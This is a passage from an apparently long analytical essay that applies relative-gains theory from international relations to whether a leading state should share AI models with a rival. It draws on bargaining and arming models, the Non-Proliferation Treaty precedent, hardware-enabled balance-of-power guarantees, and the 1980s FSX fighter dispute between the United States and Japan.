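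Drexler concedes that the value people put on power over others remains a problem. He also says that states could make themselves secure even against a much richer neighbour, but leaves the detailed case for later. His argument depends on that claim, because abundance makes a larger share less appealing only to states that feel safe.

### Refusal as hard bargaining

Two governments might trust the inspectors completely, both prefer a joint laboratory to none, and still fail to set one up because they cannot agree on terms. Fearon thought both schools had neglected this problem. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always several that both would accept but rank differently.

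Suppose the leader wants three quarters of the laboratory's inference compute and the laggard insists on half. Each would rather accept the other's terms than have no laboratory, and inspectors could enforce either version. In Fearon's model, each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

d / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)]

where d is the difference between the two proposals, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses per year without an agreement. With d at 0.25 and both costs at 0.5, the average delay is 1.4 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 2.9 years at 5 per cent.

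Patience (a low discount rate) makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because a state that expects to live with the terms for decades has good reason to hold out for better ones. Keohane's durable regimes could also make agreements harder to reach, although Fearon also thought that regimes could help bargaining by setting precedents and making a breakdown more embarrassing.

A state holding out for better terms can look, from outside, just like one concerned about relative gains. In the 1950s the United States showed little interest in agreements to limit its arms race with the Soviet Union, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unconstrained race to any agreement they could conceivably get. Fearon read the evidence differently. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet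 economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the greater American potential was therefore bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles was refusing an agreement for the time being because he expected to get better terms later.

A leader in AI could refuse an equal split of compute because it is bargaining for a larger share, as it would be if it would accept three quarters but not half. A leader concerned with relative gains would hold out for terms that protected its margin. The two motives can be hard to tell apart in practice, since the margin also gives the leader its bargaining power.

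Fearon set two conditions for a true relative gains problem. States must be unable to promise not to use their gains to extract more later, and unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their present relative power. The first condition probably holds for AI, since a state's promise about how it will use a model doesn't bind its next government. The second is more doubtful. Part of a weights file is useless on its own, but the leading state could share an older model, or share the current one after a delay. Grieco had already replied in 1993 that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect bargaining to remove the problem routinely.

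Fearon argues that the relative gains problem is itself a problem of broken promises, which makes it more like cheating than either realists or institutionalists allowed. Keohane and Axelrod's remedy of retaliating against cheaters may still fail, because a deal that shifts power can leave the loser too weak to retaliate later.

Fearon's model also implies that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Fear of cheating would therefore keep the sharing of model weights off the agenda just as effectively as concern about relative gains, so the absence of any American or Chinese proposal to share them does little to show which concern is the obstacle.

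## The case that it depends on whether force pays

Grieco listed conditions that should raise or lower k, but still treated k as part of a state's preferences. Powell's model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) leaves k out. States in the model care only about their own welfare, but they still turn down deals that favour a partner if the partner could use its larger gain to attack them and end up better off.

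*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that economists reason about firms in the same way. A firm with many competitors charges less than a monopolist, but economists assume that both want profit and attribute the difference in price to their markets.

### From the first exchange to the decision to fight

In Powell's model, two states decide whether to open their markets to each other. If they do, both become richer, though perhaps by different amounts. Either may then attack. The state that gained more has better odds of winning, because it has more to spend on its army, but even the winner loses something by fighting. It therefore compares what it could expect from a war, after those losses, with what it already has. The other state can work this out before deciding whether to open its markets. If it expects an attack, it judges the deal by how it would fare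 in the war.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Powell. Suppose the leader and the laggard each start with 50 points of wealth. (A real leader would start ahead, but equal wealth keeps the arithmetic simple.) They are considering the drug-research deal, which is worth 10 points to the leader and 16 to the laggard. If they go to war, the richer side has a two-in-three chance of winning, or each has an even chance if they are equally rich. The winner takes everything both sides own, and each side bears the cost of fighting.

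Without the deal, each state has 50 points. An attacker could expect half of the combined 100, minus its losses from the war, so neither attacks. With the deal, the leader has 60 points and the laggard has 66. An attack would give the laggard two thirds of the combined 126, or 84, before subtracting its losses from the war.

| Cost of war to each side | Laggard if it keeps the peace | Laggard if it attacks | Leader with the deal | Leader without the deal | Leader's decision |
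|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 74 | 32 | 50 | Refuse |
| 30 | 66 | 54 | 60 | 50 | Accept |

The leader's decision changes when the cost of war passes 18, but in both rows the leader wants as many points as possible for itself. Someone applying Grieco's formula would wrongly infer that k was above 1.67 in the top row and below it in the bottom row.

If the two sides had split the gains equally, each would have 63, and neither would gain by attacking, whatever the cost of war. In this example, a low cost of war therefore blocks unequal deals but not equal ones, as long as nobody cheats. But suppose the laggard takes a model worth 13 points and then withholds its hospital records. It now has 63 to the leader's 50. If the cost of war is 30, the laggard stays at peace and the leader is no worse off than before the deal. If the cost is 10, the laggard attacks, and the leader can expect only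 about 28. Fear of being cheated and fear of unequal gains thus both grow when the cost of war is low. This let Powell treat many of the differences between neorealists and neoliberals as special cases of a single model.

### Threats without a war

The laggard might never have to fight, because it could demand payment for keeping the peace. Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025) describes how scholars since the mid-1990s have come to see war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than agreements they might have reached without fighting. In the illustration, the two sides have 126 points between them if they keep the peace, compared with 106 after a war at a cost of 10. They should be able to agree on how to divide the extra 20.

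This does little to reassure the leader. The laggard would accept nothing below 74, its expected result from war, but it could push for as much as 94, which would leave the leader with the 32 it could expect from fighting. The leader does better than its original 50 only if the laggard settles for less than 76, so the leader has to trust the laggard to take less than a tenth of what peace saves. A leader could reasonably refuse to share for this reason even if it thought war very unlikely.

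But greater power does not always make force attractive. Powell (1996) tied the probability of war to the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits under the existing order. When the two roughly match, a state could win by force only about what it already has, so the losses from fighting outweigh the gains. By this reasoning, a leading state takes less risk in strengthening a rival that already has about as much territory and influence as its power could win. China claims Taiwan but does not control it, so a transfer that quickly raised China's military power would widen the gap unless something else changed too.

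### Grieco's objection

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated Powell's model and Snidal's, in which concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

His own evidence came from the Tokyo Round trade codes, where neither side could have hoped to profit by attacking the other. If concern about relative gains caused those disputes, it must have come from something other than the threat of force. One possibility is concern about influence, since a state that gains more from one agreement may be able to dictate the terms of the next. An AI leader might likewise worry that a stronger laggard would take over its export markets or set the technical standards its companies have to follow.

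Powell responded by discussing the value of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. His own choice, to hold preferences fixed and vary the constraints, is practical because outsiders can estimate the cost of a war between two states without first seeing how those states respond to a deal, whereas they can't estimate k that way. Powell's model would fail if a government refused a deal because its partner would gain more, even though the government was sure that nobody could profitably attack or threaten it.

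But a model of this kind shows only that being able to gain by using force is enough to make states care about relative gains. It can't rule out other causes, so Grieco's objection still has to be tested against evidence.

### Answering a partner's gain by arming

In the illustration, the leader waits to see whether the laggard will attack, but a real government would spend some of its own gain on defence. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argued that neorealists overlooked this response. A state that can match its partner's new weapons without spending its whole gain from trade is better off trading. Concern about relative gains should then stop a deal only if the gains are divided very unequally or if states spend most of their gains on arms.

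In a simple version of the argument, the leader needs one point of arms to offset each point the laggard spends on arms. If the laggard puts half of its 16 points into weapons, the leader spends 8 of its 10 to offset them and keeps 2. The leader would break even if the laggard spent 62.5 per cent. The general limits follow, with the value of k that would produce the same limit in Grieco's formula.

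| Share of its gain the laggard spends on arms | Most the laggard can gain for each point the leader gains | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 91% | 1.1 | 10 |

On this reading, a state with a k of 2 behaves as though its partner will turn two thirds of any gain into weapons. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, put global military spending at over 2 per cent of world output. If states spent about the same share of their gains from trade on their militaries, hardly any trade deal would be unequal enough to refuse. Rivals may put a much larger share of a new gain than of their ordinary income into arms, but two thirds would still be extraordinary.

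An AI leader would find it harder to respond in this way. Gains from trade mostly arrive as income, and income spent on weapons can't be spent on anything else. A laggard that receives a general-purpose model can use one copy in its hospitals and another in its armed forces. It must still pay for inference compute, staff and any weapons the model helps design, but it doesn't have to give up the medical benefits to get the military ones. The effective share could therefore be much higher than in trade.

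What the leader receives also matters. It could spend a cash payment on defence, but hospital records would help its armed forces only indirectly and after some years. Money would help the leader repair vulnerable software or buy air defences, but it might not help against an ability that no affordable defence could stop.

The leader has an advantage in timing because it chooses when to hand the model over and can first use it to look for weaknesses in its own networks. If the laggard built an equivalent model itself, the leader might have no such warning. The leader can therefore use Morrow's response for some uses of AI, and would be wise to prepare it before delivery.

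### When refusing trade is rational

The economists Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin later modelled how countries turn income from trade into arms, in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (2022). In their model, two countries are at peace today and face a known chance of conflict tomorrow. Each divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. Savings make a country richer tomorrow, and if there is a conflict, arms determine who gets the savings.

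The larger country saves more and arms more in total. The smaller one puts a bigger share of its income into arms and a smaller share into saving, because it has less to lose and more to win from its rival. Trade makes both richer today, but the smaller country gains more relative to its size and spends a larger share of that gain on arms. As the difference in size grows, the larger country gets less from trade and faces a rival that puts more of its own gain into arms. Beyond a certain difference, the larger country does better to refuse to trade. Numerical analysis suggests that the range of cases in which it refuses tends to widen as conflict becomes more likely.

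When the two countries are closer in size, both do best to trade despite the danger. Garfinkel and colleagues also found that if wealth is distributed evenly enough at the start, an increase in the smaller country's wealth can leave both better off. Giving away a model that costs the leader nothing to copy is a similar case. Lieshout had expected the opposite pattern, in which a much stronger state worries little about its partner's gains and near equals worry a lot. The models of Garfinkel and colleagues measure size by resources, not by skill in AI. By that measure, the United States and China, the world's two largest economies, are closer to the case in which both do best to trade.

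The historical examples in the same paper fit this pattern loosely. Before the First World War, Germany's industrial growth fed its naval expansion and relied on raw materials from British colonies and finance from London banks. British shipbuilders also used German sheet metal. Trade between the two countries nearly doubled after 1900 and was still accelerating in 1913, a year after Britain had explicitly begun preparing for a possible war. The British government believed it benefited substantially in absolute terms, if not in relative ones. The United States, by contrast, cut off trade with Japan in stages. Japan imported 90 per cent of its petroleum between 1937 and 1940, and two thirds of those imports came from the United States.

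Garfinkel and colleagues do not offer these cases as proof, and both show a limit of their model. The model treats the chance of conflict as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a refusal to trade provokes a war. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after the oil embargo. Grieco's formula also leaves out this possibility.

Trade can harm rival states even when its gains are divided equally. In an earlier model by Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013), two states dispute a resource such as land or oil, and at some world prices free trade leads them to arm so heavily that the extra security costs exceed the gains from trade. One or both would then be better off without trade. Yet free trade is always an equilibrium in the model, because neither state gains by abandoning it alone, so the two can end up trading to their mutual loss. Sharing an AI model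 could have a similar effect if it made weapons cheaper for both sides to develop, even if they divided the benefits exactly equally.

### Where the theory ended up

Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) combines many of these ideas. In its model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They use arms to deter attacks and to take territory, but arms also affect how they settle other disputes, so each has a reason to build more than defence requires. They can cooperate by limiting this competition, but only up to a "war constraint", the point at which further restraint would make an attack worthwhile.

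In this model, arming for deterrence also increases the arms needed for deterrence. A state that spends heavily on arms every year gets less out of peace, so attacking to end the expense becomes more tempting. Its rival must then arm further to deter it, and so gets less out of peace itself. This can happen even if neither state suspects the other of hidden ambitions, whereas in the usual account of the security dilemma, uncertainty about each other's aims leads satisfied states to arm.

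Fearon's model suggests a way to value a transfer of AI. Suppose a deal brings the leading state a single gain of 10 points but obliges it to spend 1 extra point a year on deterrence indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that spending has a present value of 20 points, so the state should refuse the deal even though it expects no war. An AI model that made defence easier would reduce deterrence spending, and the leading state might gain by giving it away.

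The possibility of war also changes how patience affects cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, states that value the future highly find it easier to cooperate. But Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that when states can fight, such states can have more reason to go to war, because victory would give them an advantage in later disputes and reduce what they need to spend on arms. So a government that plans for the very long term is not necessarily a safer partner for sharing AI.

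### What this predicts about AI

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a full-scale war between them could harm each far more than victory would benefit it. Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that above a certain level of destruction, peace is stable however resources are divided, and even if the gains from trade are negligible. Powell's position therefore implies that nuclear deterrence should weaken concern about relative gains. A state that leads in AI and is confident in its deterrent should judge an offer mainly by what it receives in return, whether its lead is two months or a year.

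That confidence applies only to conflicts in which nuclear retaliation is credible. A laggard might use a shared model to break into a power grid, or to enforce a blockade more effectively, and expect a response it could tolerate. Force, or the threat of it, could still benefit the laggard at that level. The leader should therefore be more willing to share AI for medicine than AI for finding software flaws, although it may be unable to share one without the other if the model is general-purpose.

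A technology that threatened deterrence should fully revive the concern about relative gains. If AI helped a state find its rival's missile submarines or disable the systems that pass on launch orders, it might expect to strike without suffering full retaliation. War would then do less harm to the attacker, and the leader would be back in the top row of the first table. Whether AI can do any of this is disputed, but a deal could fail just because a government believes it might.

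Partly eroding deterrence could be especially harmful. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model to cases where attacking becomes easier. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a modest number of weapons then keeps the peace. Trager concludes that as the advantage shifts towards offence, states' welfare first falls and later partly recovers, so they are worst off in between. AI that made nuclear forces somewhat vulnerable might push both states into that range.

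The more the leader could lose, the less doubt it takes to block a deal. In the first illustration, the leader gets 50 points if it refuses to share. If it shares, it gets 60 if the peace holds and 32 if a cheap war follows, so it should share as long as it puts the chance of such a war below 36 per cent. If defeat meant lasting subjection, which the leader valued at −1,000, it should refuse at any chance above about 1 per cent.

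## The case for sharing in return for restraint

A leader may value the laggard's promise to stop racing more than its money or hospital records. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which the leader shares its older discoveries and the laggard gives up its attempt to build the most powerful AI. Either can go back to racing if the other breaks its word. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of weapons work. The paper is a preliminary draft. Its publisher, GovAI, lists no version later than July 2022 in *International institutions and agreements*.

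### The moves and the payoffs

Each state in the model has a stock of AI discoveries, and the gap is how many more discoveries the leader has than the laggard. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and some chance of causing a "failure", an accident, misuse or other event that harms both states equally. Once the results are known, the leader decides how many discoveries to give the laggard. A shared discovery carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it out.

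Transformative AI is a breakthrough, at some unknown point ahead, large enough to change the strategic situation permanently. Each discovery that advances the frontier is equally likely to be that breakthrough. The race ends when the first state reaches it and wins. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

Ordinary discoveries pay as well. One that only the leader has is worth α per period to it, and one that both states have is worth half of α to each. A period of research costs 1. Stafford and Trager's main example uses these values:

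| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor per period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Cost of a failure to each state (λ) times its probability per period of research (φ) | 0.25 |
| α | Value of a discovery per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's benefit per period | 1 |
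| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share transformative AI. If the leader skips a handover or the laggard does any research, both race until one wins, and they never return to the bargain.

### Why a leader would give discoveries away

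Sharing a discovery halves what the leader earns from it, from 0.9 to 0.45 a period. Over an unlimited future, that loss is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.95) = 9, or nine times the cost of a period of research. The laggard gains the same amount, so each handover looks like a clear case of the relative gains problem.

But the laggard would keep learning even if the leader refused to share. If it raced, it would make discoveries at the same rate as the leader, so the bargain gives it about as many as it would have made alone. The bargain also keeps the leader's margin fixed, whereas in a race luck could widen or close it. Lieshout complained that Grieco's calculation left out what happens after a refusal, and here that omission would change the conclusion about whether to share.

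The leader shares its discoveries and in return is certain to win. It also suffers only from its own failures, which lowers its expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25 a period. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it saves the cost of research, avoids the failures it would have caused, and keeps receiving technology that works.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

With these values, a deal is possible only at a gap of 2. Stafford and Trager report which side accepts at each gap, and the percentages and amounts below follow from their payoffs. The laggard chooses between accepting the bargain and racing immediately. The leader chooses between handing over a discovery when it is due and keeping it, which would start a race with the leader one discovery further ahead.

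| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the bargain | Leader's gain from a handover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Both accept |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | Leader refuses |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.3 | Leader refuses |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to agree to restraint. A laggard three discoveries behind would gladly agree, but by then the leader is no longer worried enough to share a discovery in return. If the laggard has no hope of winning, the leader gains 9 by withholding a discovery and loses only about 6.7 from the race that follows.

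The states in this model care only about their own payoffs, so their k is zero. At a gap of 2, the bargain as a whole leaves the leader about 12 points better off than a race would, and the laggard only about 2. A leader concerned with relative gains should therefore like it. But each time a handover is due, making it gains the leader 0.8 and the laggard 14.8, so by Grieco's formula a leader with a k above 0.06 would keep the discovery. A laggard with a k above 0.22 would never enter the bargain, because the leader gains so much more from it. These limits are probably too strict, since the payoffs already include the harm that the laggard's knowledge does to the leader. Even so, the bargain in this example works only for states that put very little weight on the difference in gains itself.

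### Higher stakes, and cases with no deal

Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. In a second example, Stafford and Trager change only the penalty for losing, κ, cutting it from 4 to 1. The laggard then accepts at any gap, since losing is not so bad. The leader refuses at every gap, because it no longer fears losing enough to share in exchange for safety. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share with a laggard far enough behind to accept.

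Higher stakes also change which gaps allow a deal. If the penalty for losing were 20 per period, the laggard would accept only when it was at least 4 discoveries behind, and the leader would share only when it was at most 5 ahead. A laggard 2 discoveries behind would now race, although it would have accepted the deal with a penalty of 4.

The other important quantity is α, the everyday value of a discovery. When α is below about 0.33 in this example, a laggard far enough behind doesn't find research worthwhile and drops out even if the leader offers it nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would keep racing, but the leader will share at any gap just to avoid the laggard's accidents. Above 0.5, the leader stops sharing once the gap is large, which produces what Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". When α reaches 1.2, the leader will share only at a gap of 1 and the laggard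 will accept only at gaps of 2 or more, so they can't reach a deal at any gap.

This is a problem for AI, because ordinary advances are already valuable. A state that gains a lot from each new AI model has a strong reason to keep it to itself, and its rival has a strong reason to build its own. Stafford and Trager do not estimate α or any other value from data, so their model cannot show whether the United States and China are in the range where a deal is possible.

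### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their precedent. The treaty text, on the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In exchange, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

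By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a treaty that would stop the transfer of weapons technology, and they had not planned to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these states could build a weapon within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to include the guarantee. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their own result. In their account, the nuclear powers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close and wanted help with nuclear energy.

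Stafford and Trager acknowledge that Dane Swango, who has studied the negotiations, rejects the idea that states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian nuclear aid. In Swango's account, the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced weapons, and it helped some that stayed outside the treaty. American allies also had a promise of nuclear protection, which may have mattered to them more than reactors did. Civilian aid can't fully explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons when about 40 could build them.

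The precedent is also a poor fit for sharing between chief rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both offered technology to weaker states while keeping their own weapons, and neither asked the other to stay behind. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would require one of them to stay behind the other.

The main objection to the treaty's bargain is that civilian help spread the ability to build weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Some of this correlation could come from countries that sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb. But the ways civilian help can contribute to weapons programmes are well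 documented. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied, as a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations describes. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists under civilian cooperation, and that training later helped North Korea's weapons work.

India had never signed the treaty, so its test does not show that the bargain failed. After the test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons (2020) argues from case studies in *Supply to Deny* that this condition persuaded states to join. Stafford and Trager add that Fuhrmann's own study found states less likely to start a weapons programme once they had signed the treaty. Combining aid with a promise of restraint may therefore hold back a state that would be tempted to build weapons if it received aid alone.

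North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In Stafford and Trager's model, a right to leave is useful because the laggard's ability to race again gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Cash can fail where sharing works, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead can safely stop paying. But the right to leave also lets a laggard collect several years of technology and then withdraw.

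Inspectors enforce the nuclear bargain largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable material to withhold.

### A single supplier and a countable gap

A leader can punish a laggard by cutting off technology only if the laggard can't get it elsewhere. Gibbons (2021) points out that Egypt arranged Russian and Chinese help for a planned nuclear reactor despite refusing to accept the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. With AI, a laggard may be able to get an alternative for free. If developers publish the weights of models only a little behind the frontier, the older discoveries that the bargain offers are worth little to a laggard, and threatening to stop sharing them gives the leader little leverage.

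Stafford and Trager's model also leaves out discoveries that reach the laggard without the leader's consent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes them, but it models a different agreement, in which both states pause development. In its main scenario, the laggard is six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This figure follows from the scenario's assumptions and is not a measurement. If the true share were close to that, much of what the leader offered in return for restraint would already be reaching the laggard without a deal.

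The gap is hard to define. In Stafford and Trager's model, everyone can count discoveries, and a difference of one can decide whether a deal is possible. They leave aside how governments would count discoveries in practice, but suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If progress speeds up, a fixed delay would let the capability gap grow. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A laggard with six-month-old research would be slightly behind at the start of the 18 months and less than halfway along at the end.

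A constant gap in capability might not mean a constant danger either. Gan distinguishes the gap from the time a laggard would need to close it if the leader stood still. During the pause both states keep adding computing power, so a laggard that secretly resumed work would catch up faster the later it started. The time it needed would fall from 12 months at the outset to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, while the visible gap stayed the same. The bargain in which the leader continues development is different, because the leader would still be advancing as the laggard tried to catch up. But the laggard could still gain chips while the gap stayed the same, and the leader's estimate of the risk would soon be out of date.

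Gan also finds that agreements are harder between states with similar resources. A laggard six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months in the main scenario. This supports Stafford and Trager's result that a close laggard is hard to satisfy, but the reason in Gan's model is different: a close rival leaves too little time to respond to cheating.

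Measurement would be difficult even with an agreed definition. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what an AI model can do. A leader could show that its best model passed certain tests, but it could not prove that the model had no further abilities. However, Stafford and Trager found that some bargains survive even when one side cannot observe any of the other's research or discoveries.

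### A laggard that accepts defeat

Under the bargain, the laggard lets its rival reach transformative AI first. In the main example, the laggard loses 4 per period if defeated, and the technology it receives compensates it for giving up its chance to be first. A government that expected defeat to end its independence would put the loss far higher. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a frontier AI project run by the United States and its allies, concedes that adversaries could feel threatened if advanced AI might endanger their security, sovereignty and regime stability.

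Such a government can also attack the leader's data centres or sabotage its training runs, options that are not in the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which the risk of sabotage and pre-emptive attack gives states a reason to open their projects to verification. Stafford and Trager name conflict and sabotage as possible extensions of their model. Adding them could make a bargain more likely, since a leader would concede more to avoid an attack, or prevent one, since a laggard far behind could still threaten the leader and would demand more.

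Some proposals would have every side give up the race instead of asking one side to concede it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require every party, including the leader, to renounce superintelligence and stop work that materially advances toward it. That protects the laggard better, but it removes the leader's reason to share, which was the chance to win the race.

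### Balance of power guarantees

Another way to reassure the laggard is to let AI development continue but keep the leader from getting far ahead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call such commitments "balance of power guarantees". Many of them would rely on AI chips with a built-in, tamper-protected processor that could prove to other states how the chip had been used, or block computations that broke agreed rules. Rival governments would first have to trust the processor, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough. They suggest that both sides develop a design together, or use chips that contain duplicate parts from each side and lock if those parts produce different results.

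The easiest guarantee to check would be a limit on what goes into training, such as the size of a model or the amount of computation. But better methods would let states build more capable models within that limit, and a state with more chips could use its AI to find such methods sooner. A limit on what models can do would avoid this problem, but it would require tests that a state could not fool by hiding its model's abilities. A state with more chips could also still run more copies of an equally good model.

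States could also agree that the leader must share its best models. With the right chips, the recipient could run a model in complete privacy but could not copy out the weights or remove the safeguards, which are two of the main worries about handing over a weights file. The leader still could not withdraw the model later. A chip could in principle block a new model from running until other states had received it, but that would be hard to arrange without a trusted third party to hold the model. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely enforce sharing through ordinary diplomacy, perhaps with the recipient paying a market price.

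A veto would work more indirectly, by giving each group of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this power regularly, but it would help a laggard persuade the leader to slow down or share. The remaining options on their list are a cap on each state's total data-centre computing, a single international project for all frontier development, and a freeze on the size of armed forces. The freeze would work only as long as states needed new equipment, such as large numbers of drones, to turn AI into military power, and it would do little about cyberattacks.

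Aarne and Petrie admit that these guarantees are "a big ask", because most of them require the leader to give up a very large advantage. States would also have to agree on which balance of power to preserve, and the laggard would be unlikely to want to preserve one it thought unfair. If the chips enforce rules automatically, a state that secretly learned to defeat the restrictions could become the only one free of them, and fear of this might keep others from joining. Even so, Aarne and Petrie's rough calculation suggests that a fairly small risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement.

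A leader would much rather give what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader would promise not to threaten other states' security with its AI, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents, but would otherwise develop AI as fast as it liked. Other states could watch for known dangers such as advanced missile defence, but they might have to monitor the leader's entire research system to rule out weapons nobody has thought of yet. By the time such a weapon appeared, the laggard could be too weak to object, so it has good reason to press for a balance of power guarantee early, while it still has military and economic strength to bargain with. The leader also has a reason to settle early in Stafford and Trager's model, because it is most willing to share while the laggard could still win.

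## Do states and citizens act on relative gains? The FSX fighter and survey experiments

In November 1988 the United States agreed to share the design of a front-line fighter aircraft with Japan, its military ally, for a project called the FSX. It then spent much of the following year arguing about whether Japan would gain too much. The dispute is good evidence on relative gains because Washington had made a real offer of technology and American agencies counted what they released and what they held back. In survey experiments, by contrast, researchers can change who gains more from a deal, keep everything else the same, and see whether ordinary people change their minds.

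### Japan's plan for its own fighter

American help had largely rebuilt the Japanese aircraft industry after the Second World War. According to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024), a history of the dispute, Japan's forces used 36 types of aircraft between the 1950s and the late 1980s. Japan bought nine of them from the United States and built 16 jointly with American companies. Japanese firms moved from repairs to assembling kits and then to building advanced aircraft, and they needed more American technology at every stage. The US government withheld some of it, and the F-15 fighters that Japan built under a 1978 agreement contained "black boxes" that Japanese engineers could not open.

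In 1982 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that these agreements were creating a competitor. Japan had only 3 to 4 per cent of world aircraft sales, but Japanese companies made F-15 parts and civilian parts on the same production lines, so what they learned from one could help with the other. The GAO quoted a 1976 Pentagon study's warning that the "release of know-how is an irreversible decision", though that study was mainly about technology leaking to the Soviet Union and Japan was an ally.

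By 1985 Japan's official policy was to develop its next fighter alone. The trade and industry ministry wanted Japanese engineers to learn how to combine an aircraft's systems, a skill they could also use on airliners. The defence agency wanted national prestige as well as a good aircraft. The finance and foreign ministries worried about the American reaction. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a RAND Corporation history, reports that American officials began pressing Japan that summer to modify an American fighter instead. They wanted the two countries' aircraft to work together and thought Japan had better uses for its defence budget. They also hoped to prevent the growth of an arms industry that could support a more independent Japanese security policy.

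The Pentagon was therefore concerned about Japan's power before Congress took much interest, but it saw sharing as a way to limit that power. Japan could probably build a fighter alone, and a modified American design would leave it less independent than a design of its own. Stafford and Trager's bargain for AI is similar in that the leader gives away technology so that the laggard will drop a rival project.

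After more than two years of negotiation, the governments agreed to develop a modified version of the F-16, made by General Dynamics. Japan would pay the whole $1.2 billion development cost and then buy at least 130 aircraft, with production contracts worth $5 billion. American companies could expect about $480 million of the development spending and between $1.75 billion and $2.25 billion of the production spending. The United States would also receive, free of charge, any technology Japan derived from the F-16 design, and could license the rest.

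### The fight over a "giveaway"

Critics attacked the agreement as soon as it reached Congress in early 1989. Senator John Heinz called it a "fire sale" in the *Washington Post*. He argued that Japan would get the know-how for $500 million, though General Dynamics had spent more than $7 billion developing and producing the F-16. He added that nothing in the agreement would stop Japan from using the technology in civilian aircraft, or from dropping the project and starting a similar one without the Americans.

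The Commerce Department led the opposition inside the government, with support from officials in the trade representative's office, the Treasury, NASA and the CIA, among others. The Defense and State Departments defended the deal. Joan McEntee, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that a key question had been whether the project would let Japan "narrow the gap with the US in commercial aerospace production". A realist would describe the concern in almost the same way, though this gap was in airliners.

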